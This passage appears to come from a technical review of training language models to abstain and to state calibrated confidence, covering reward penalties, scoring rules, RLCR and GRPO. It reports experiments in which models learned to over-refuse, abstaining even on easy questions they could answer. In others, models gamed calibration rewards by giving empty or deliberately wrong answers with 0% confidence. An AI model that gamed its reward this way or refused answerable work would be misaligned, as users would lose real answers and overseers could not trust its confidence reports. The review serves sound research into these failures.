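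Their other variations mostly favoured the simple reward:

- **Model size.** The net score on CRAG (correct minus wrong) rose from 1.9 to 27.4 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, from 29.1 to 40.0 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 32.1 to 40.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models gained less because they made fewer errors to begin with. GPT-5 scored 42.3 on the same test, with 24.7% of its answers wrong against 17.3% for the trained 70B model.
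- **Learning from fixed examples.** Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses collected in advance, reached only 6.8. Repeating it with fresh pairs brought the score to 28.0 in the third round, but it fell back to 19.0 in the fourth.
- **Rewarding the reasoning.** Adding a bonus for good reasoning raised the judged quality of the reasoning from 56.6% to 59.1% and lowered the net score from 37.2 to 36.1. Two other ways of combining the rewards improved neither.
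- **Changing the judge.** Three different judge models gave the trained Llama model net scores between 35.6 and 39.7, so the result does not depend on the particular judge used for testing.
- **Mathematics.** On GSM8K, which is far from the training questions, correct answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6% and wrong ones fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. Abstentions stayed below 3%.

Smaller models can react much more sharply to the same change in rewards. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and the reward for abstaining was set to one of four values.

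| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining at the first setting, and neither model abstained there. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right, which is between the second and third thresholds, and its abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% between those two settings. Qwen started at 67.5%, above even the highest threshold, and its abstentions rose gradually. Jha and colleagues credit the larger model with greater robustness, but the two models also differ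 in accuracy and come from different companies, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of size. Granite seems to have abstained too often at the last setting. At the third, 71% of the answers it gave were correct, so it could apparently pick out some questions that were still worth answering at the last setting's 65% threshold.

The tradeoff is also less attractive than in TruthRL. Compared with the untrained Qwen model, which had no option to abstain, the most cautious version gave 22 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 19.5 fewer correct ones. The cautious version is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is at least 0.88 times the benefit of a correct one. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points could easily be due to chance.

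The same reward can have different effects depending on how the model behaves before training. On competition mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before training, and after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never did. When Jha and colleagues first taught it to say "I don't know" with R-Tuning, it abstained on 44% of the problems at a reward of −0.5 and on 96% at a reward of 0. On the medical questions, the same two steps left abstentions between 4% and 8% at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1. A developer therefore can't predict the result from the threshold formula and has to try several rewards.

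A developer who knows which training questions have an answer can penalize the model for abstaining only on those. *Abstain-R1*, the scheme that rewards a model for identifying missing information, compares penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for such abstentions. With no penalty, the model handled unanswerable questions best but refused many answerable ones, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer needless refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable questions.

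### Who should set the price

No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym expansion, which does little harm, with an invented elevator capacity limit. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, or thresholds of 50% and 99%. They also want the penalty to reflect how long an answer takes to check, which can be milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof.

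A developer who fixes the penalty in training sets the same confidence threshold for everyone who uses the model. A quiz app and a hospital would both get TruthRL's 50% threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how far apart they are. So any penalty above zero fits the ranking.

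The company that builds a product on the model knows more than the model's developer about the harm an error could do, and the user may know more still. But the user is not always the person harmed. If a doctor asks about a dose and gets a wrong answer, the harm falls on the patient. This is a reason for the developer or the hospital to set a minimum penalty for wrong answers that users can raise but not lower. The model must then be able to follow a penalty stated in its instructions.

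### Can one model follow a stated price?

In tests so far, models have mostly responded too little to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, on tests of school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions and right on the rest averages −9.1 points per question. Kalai and colleagues later tested four models on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, and those models responded to the penalty, but too weakly. The difference may be due to the models or the questions. More recent models may also follow a stated penalty more closely.

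When abstentions rise, the cause may be the prompt's wording rather than the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave Kalai and colleagues' rubric to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstentions, but it lowered them by 5.5 percentage points without that line and by 0.8 points with it. Kim and Jung likewise found that an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty.

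Moon also checked individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer does not depend on the threshold, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. One of the 12 versions did this on 40% of the questions, and the average was 13.5%.

These failures could arise because the models do not know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain. A model told 70%, for example, should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it perfectly). Some of them gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which complicates the result. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored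 higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about three points.

Training helps somewhat. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with a penalty that varied from 0 to 10 and appeared in the prompt. The model abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match separate models trained at one penalty each. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on and at which it should have answered more. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

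Neither version scored clearly above always abstaining at the 75% threshold, and both were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, each answered about 93% of questions at that threshold. A company that relied on such a model could lose the safeguard of abstention by asking for shorter answers. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which scored above always abstaining at 75%.

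The alternative is to apply the penalty for a wrong answer outside the model. The model answers every question and estimates its chance of being right, and a separate program withholds the answer if the estimate is below a threshold. Raising the threshold therefore can't increase the number of answers. Moon tried this on the 12 models, after correcting their estimates using questions with known answers. They answered 46% of questions at a 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At the 50% threshold, they scored well above the same models with the "I abstain" line.

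Whoever sets the penalty for a wrong answer, the program needs confidence estimates that are accurate for the questions people ask. When Moon corrected the estimates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the correction to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored lower than if they had never answered.

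## Training the model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence in its response by rewarding it when that confidence is accurate, rather than correcting its confidence estimates after training, as Moon did. For example, the model answers "Production Guild of Great Britain, 40%", the grader checks the answer, and a formula calculates the reward from the result and the 40%.

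Some scoring formulas that look sensible encourage dishonesty. Suppose the model's penalty is the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.42 when it states 70% confidence, but only 0.30 when it states 100%. It would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

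### Two scores that favour honesty

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because its expected value is best when the stated confidence is the true probability. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging forecasts, squares the gap. If the model states a confidence q and its true chance of being correct is p, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

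Lower is better. Only (q − p)² depends on what the model states, and it is zero only when q equals p.

Log loss is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected value with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at q = p.

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident errors.

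| Confidence stated for a wrong answer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1.00 | infinite |

Log loss gives an infinite penalty for a single error stated with complete certainty, so developers who use it limit the confidence to a range that stops just short of 0% and 100%.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

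A model can get a perfect score under either rule by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being correct. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The table shows the rewards for a model with a 70% chance of being correct.

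| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of q, its average score is p² − (q − p)². The model scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true probability of being correct, which gives an average of p².

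Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed both necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so low confidence was often warranted. The model had to reason, answer, briefly analyze what might be wrong, and then state its confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained a second model on correctness alone and a classifier to predict when that model was right.

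The calibration error in the next table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar stated confidence. An error of 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
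| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. It also made the model's confidence more informative, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. On HotpotQA, it was 0.50 for the model trained on correctness and 0.69 for RLCR.

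MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a summary from the researchers' university, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%. The error fell that much on HotpotQA, but by just over half on the six other tests. The summary also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. In this experiment, that happened only on the other tests, while on HotpotQA calibration error fell as accuracy rose.

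The average for the other tests also hides errors in both directions. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, RLCR got 12% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it got 91% right and had an error of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. The model trained on correctness had an error of only 0.09 there, because it was almost always highly confident and the questions happened to be easy.

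One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud). The model trained on correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence. A program that withholds answers below 50% confidence would have blocked only the second.

The written analysis helps, but the reward matters more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank by more than half. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

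The analysis can also miss the actual mistake. In one problem, five friends watch some films together and others in smaller groups, and the model must count the different films. An RLCR model trained on mathematics did not subtract the repeats within the smaller groups and answered 71 instead of 63. It stated 60% confidence, but its analysis attributed the uncertainty to the wording of the problem, which would have misled a reader who relied on it to find the error.

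Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy on mathematics tests was 72.7%, compared with 72.9% for the correctness reward, and calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26. Damani and colleagues also tried showing the model 500 examples of good analyses first. This improved calibration but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, largely because the model put stray numbers in its answers to non-mathematical questions. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

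The method worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3 8B. On HotpotQA, that model's calibration error was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after training on correctness, compared with 0.09 and 0.38 for OLMo 2 7B.

### Training only the confidence

Another approach trains only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They treated the answers as fixed and rewarded the stated confidence using a capped version of log loss. On TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

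The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. The error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions, but on CommonsenseQA it was 0.282 before training and 0.293 after. AUROC on CommonsenseQA still rose from 0.54 to 0.64, so the confidence scores became more useful for ranking answers even though they were no more accurate. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

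This method protects accuracy because it doesn't train the answer. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained on correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone. When they applied this reward to the whole response, the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earns a perfect Brier score, and its accuracy fell to 0%. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

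### When a wrong answer pays

Adding a reward for correctness does not always prevent this collapse, because the calibration term can outweigh it. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier term in the RLCR reward to get better calibration. A model with a 30% chance of being correct that answers honestly now earns

0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12

on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it earns 0. The next table compares honest attempts under three rewards, each of which gives 1 point for a correct answer before subtracting the score.

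| Chance of being correct | Brier score (RLCR) | Doubled Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all three rewards. With the doubled Brier score, this is more than an honest attempt earns on average when its chance of being correct is below 50%. With log loss, the cutoff is about 65%. Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence also earns 0, because the grader counts it as wrong. Such a reward therefore sets an implicit threshold for answering, which the developer may not know about.

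Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when a reward avoids this problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward must meet three conditions:

- **Honesty.** For every c, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0, where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change with confidence. A model whose chance of being correct is exactly c then gains nothing by nudging its stated confidence up or down.
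- **Direction.** Raising the confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
- **Effort.** As confidence approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The doubled Brier score fails the third condition because, at 0% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With the ordinary Brier score both earn 0, so RLCR barely meets the condition. Damani and colleagues had reached the same limit by finding that the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the largest extra penalty the score can give a correct answer over a wrong one at the same confidence. That penalty is 1 for the Brier score but has no upper limit for log loss, so with log loss no fixed reward for correctness is large enough unless the developer caps the confidence.

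Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with each reward. They used their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and two sets of math problems, DeepMath and BigMath. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions in each dataset.

| Reward | Modified HotpotQA | DeepMath | BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
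| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness and log loss | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness and log loss with a small weight | 20.9% | 42.6% | 31.4% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, accuracy on modified HotpotQA fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. Testing only on the easy questions could therefore miss much of the drop. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero even on easy problems, which the model trained on correctness solved 53% of the time. The incentive to give up applies only when the chance of answering correctly is below 50%, so the model probably also gave up on many problems worth attempting.

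The theory does not predict when a model will learn to exploit the loophole. The doubled Brier score did almost no harm on BigMath. Damani and colleagues also found that the harm from log loss varied by task. On an artificial task where the model had to guess which of five outcomes came next from few clues, accuracy fell to zero with log loss, compared with 34.4% with the Brier score. On HotpotQA, the log loss version still got 59.5% right.

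Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good training either. One reward from Tan and colleagues, a hybrid of the Brier score and log loss, meets all three, but training with it gave only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems. The size of the incentive may matter as well as its direction. Under RLCR, raising the chance of success on a hard problem from 5% to 10% increases the expected reward by only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under a correctness reward. Halving the Brier term would raise that gain to about 0.029, and stating honest confidence would still maximize the expected reward, but the incentive to be calibrated would be weaker.

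Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models mostly erred in the intended direction. A developer of a medical tool might accept some underconfidence to get fewer confident mistakes.

### One reward for every threshold

The RLCR reward is an average of penalties for wrong answers, although it looks quite different from a single such penalty. Suppose a grader scores the same response at every answer threshold t from 0 to 1. If the stated confidence q is below t, the grader treats the response as an abstention, which earns 0. Otherwise, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −t/(1 − t), as in an open rubric.

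Now let the grader average these scores, giving threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). Only thresholds below q contribute:

Correct answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

Wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that other weights also give rewards that meet their conditions, as long as no weight is negative and the total for a correct answer stays finite.

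Training this way prepares the model for all thresholds at once, so the quiz app and the hospital can use the same model and each choose its own threshold afterwards. Training at one threshold teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, about ten times that of RLCR. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a model that always has to answer and report a confidence also cannot end up refusing everything during training.

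The weights matter for strict users because RLCR puts only 1% of its total weight on thresholds above 90%. Suppose a model states 99% confidence when its true chance of being right is 90%. RLCR lowers its reward by only 0.0081 on average, which gives it very little incentive to correct the exaggeration. A hospital with a 99% threshold would accept the answer and, with the matching penalty of 99 for a wrong answer, score −9 on average. The log loss penalty for the same exaggeration is about 0.14, 18 times as large as RLCR's, because log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds.

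In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first put a random threshold in each prompt and penalized wrong answers to match. The model hardly responded to the threshold, and it abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. So they had the model state its confidence instead, and averaged the reward over thresholds. One version gave the same reward as RLCR. Another put more weight on very low and very high thresholds, which gave a capped form of log loss.

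After training on mathematics with the RLCR-type reward, Qwen3 4B solved 39.5% of BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, compared with 36.1% after training on correctness. Its calibration error was 0.18, down from 0.56 with correctness training. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025 that solved 68% of the problems. A small model can therefore be better than a large one at telling which of its answers are right, even if it gets far fewer right.

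The benefit was smaller on factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model got 5.8% of the answers right, and its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before any of this training and close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. The model was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of roughly 50%. This result only partly supports Wu and colleagues' claim that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects.

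They also tested a confidence estimate that the model doesn't have to write out. Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict the reward, and its prediction can be used to estimate the chance that an answer is correct. This estimate was the best calibrated of all on BeyondAIME, with an error of 0.06. On SimpleQA its error was 0.67, worse than the stated confidence.

A single confidence score may also be too coarse for a long answer in which only one step is doubtful. Wu and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in each step of a solution, although the grader checked only the final answer. Multiplying these confidences masked overconfidence in individual steps, because ten steps at 80% each give 11%, a suitably low figure for a wrong solution. Using the lowest confidence instead trained the model to single out its weakest step. AUROC for individual steps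 rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest confidence.

### How GRPO can undo the score

Training with a proper scoring rule can still make a model overconfident if the training algorithm distorts the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict events that depend on chance and found that GRPO causes this problem when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

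Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%. Under log loss, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 better if the event happens and 1.10 worse if it does not. On average it is 0.15 worse, so training should favour the 70% forecast. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap into advantages of +1 and −1, which removes the larger penalty for a confident miss. The 90% forecast then gets +1 seven times out of ten and −1 the other three, so training favours it.

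Bereket and Leskovec first trained a very simple model on made-up events from 20 categories, each with its own probability. With standard GRPO, the model predicted 99% for every category whose true probability was above 50% and 1% for every category below. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3 4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell.

| Calibration error | Made-up events | Gene experiments |
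|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |

Accuracy was almost the same with and without the division, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

The same distortion could occur with factual questions, even though each answer is either right or wrong. If a model is right on 70% of some type of question and cannot tell which ones, its correctness looks random, and a group of responses that all give the same answer will be all right or all wrong. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division.

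### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

A more basic doubt is that a model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence before being told about the second stage. Each model then saw its own answer and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

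The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. AUROC was typically 0.13 higher for the choice than for correctness when models stated confidence in words, and 0.20 higher when they gave a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also looked at the probability that each model assigned to its chosen option. This probability separated correct from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, and its AUROCs for choice and correctness typically differed by only 0.02.

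This pattern could arise even if stated confidence is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness, because a model might abstain whenever its confidence is below some level, and its confidence would then predict abstention very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Kumaran found a similar gap in four reasoning models. In Gemma 4, altering the internal activity associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

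Kumaran prompted existing models and did not train any with a proper scoring rule. Training can make stated confidence a much better predictor of correctness. In *Rewarding Doubt*, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. However, that result does not show whether a separate readiness to commit to an answer still affects the stated confidence. If it does, the effect could matter most on unfamiliar questions, where calibration is weakest.

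Option probabilities are hard to use in place of stated confidence. Many companies do not give users access to them, and a model that reasons before answering has usually settled on its answer before writing it down, which raises the probability. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the probability of the answer's words ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69), but the probability had a calibration error of 0.36. On the six other tests, it ranked answers worse than stated confidence did (0.60 against 0.68).

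## How training tips a model into refusing everything, and how to prevent it

A reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain more and more, even on questions it could answer. Once it abstains on everything, it stops learning because all its responses earn the same reward. Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions with TruthRL's ternary reward. With a batch size of 64, abstentions quickly reached 100%. Batches of 128 and 256 did better, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

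### Groups with no correct answer

When a group of responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO always reinforces abstaining. The group's mean reward lies between the rewards for wrong answers and abstentions, so every abstention is above the mean and every wrong answer below it. Lowering the reward for abstaining does not change this, as long as it stays above the reward for a wrong answer.

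Gao and colleagues drew eight responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Of the groups of eight that could change how often the models abstain, most contained only wrong answers and abstentions. They blame these groups for an "abstention trap", in which the model learns to abstain before training has strengthened its correct answers.

Reinforcing abstention is right when the model can't answer a question, but the same parameters affect other questions, so the model also starts abstaining on some it can answer. Correct answers then become rarer in its groups of sampled responses. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it answers a question. If it always answers, fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups of eight responses lack a correct answer. If it answers only one time in ten, 61% of groups lack one. In 43% of groups, all eight responses are abstentions, which provide no training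 signal. Another 18% contain wrong answers but no correct ones, and these groups push the model further towards abstaining.

### How GRPO erases the penalty

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer makes no difference in these groups. Suppose seven of eight responses are abstentions, which earn 0, and one is a wrong answer, which earns −λ. The mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

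(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The penalty cancels out. The next table shows that it matters only when a group contains all three kinds of response.

| Group of eight | Penalty | Advantage of a correct answer | Of an abstention | Of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | any | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 wrong, 4 abstentions | any | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | any | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |
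| 1 correct, 7 abstentions | any | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| 1 correct, 1 wrong, 6 abstentions | 1 | +2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 correct, 1 wrong, 6 abstentions | 9 | +0.66 | +0.33 | −2.63 |

Che and colleagues show that the answer threshold becomes 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose, once a model abstains so often that a group rarely contains more than one answer. In that case, a correct answer gets an advantage of +√7 and a wrong one gets −√7. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an average advantage of √7 × (2p − 1), which is positive only when p is above 50%.

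With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, so it should abstain on a question it gets right 70% of the time. Training pushes it towards abstaining while it still answers often, but back towards answering once answers are rare. The model settles at an intermediate rate of answering that depends on the group size rather than the penalty.

Small rewards for abstaining are distorted in the same way. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention a fixed amount. When abstaining earned 0.05, the model should have abstained only if its chance of being right was below 5%, but after training it abstained on 99.9% of test questions and got none right. A model trained with 0 for abstaining got 49% right. They used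 groups of sixteen responses, in which a single abstention among fifteen wrong answers has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, whether it earns 0.05 or 0.5. They also point out that refusing is easier than searching.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the penalty, just as it restores the scoring of stated confidence. But it does not prevent the collapse. When Che and colleagues trained full language models without the division, the models still stopped answering.

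### Why the KL penalty does not pull the model back

Developers might expect the KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that it fails here because its pull fades along with the reward's. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question, v the log-odds ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and v₀ the log-odds before training. Training changes v in proportion to

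*a*(1 − *a*) × [p − λ(1 − p) − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket, p − λ(1 − p), is the expected score for answering, and the second is the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. At that last rate, the reward's push is about 2,500 times weaker than at 50%. The KL pull shrinks more slowly, because v has moved further from v₀, but it also gets close to zero.

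The reward's effect fades as the model answers less, because only responses that contain an answer provide information about the reward for answering. The KL penalty's effect fades because the penalty for total abstention is limited. For a model that starts out answering 88% of questions, the divergence from answering nothing is ln(1/0.12), or 2.1. At a typical β of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.002 points, far less than the model can gain by avoiding wrong answers. Swapping the two models in the KL formula, which standard training doesn't do, would make the penalty grow without limit as answers disappeared, so some answering would survive.

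This fading is harmful mainly because questions share parameters in a real model. If answering loses points on most questions, the shared tendency to answer falls for all of them. If each question had its own log-odds of answering, the model would move towards answering where the expected score is positive and towards abstaining where it is negative, and a weak KL penalty would leave nearly every question on the right side of the threshold.

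Some training methods discard groups whose responses all earn the same reward and sample new questions until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this does not slow the collapse. Each training step changes the model more but requires sampling more responses, so the reward's effect per response stays the same.

### Models that stopped answering easy questions

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B, with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The model initially got four fifths of the training questions right only 15% to 35% of the time, and the other fifth at least 90% of the time. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, which meant the model should answer only if its chance of being right was above 82%. It should therefore have learned to answer the easy fifth and abstain on the rest.

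Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering a hard question correctly and a 96% chance of answering an easy one correctly. It scores about −2.3 per question if it answers everything, 0 if it abstains on everything, and about 0.16 if it answers only the easy questions. Abstaining on everything therefore achieves nearly all the possible improvement, and learning which questions to answer adds very little.

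They allowed the model only two options for its first token, one that began an answer and one that refused and ended the response, so they could read off the exact probability of answering. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. They then repeated the three runs with the same KL penalty and random numbers, but ignored the rewards from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the original runs, the reward signal was exactly zero and the pull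 from the KL penalty was almost zero.

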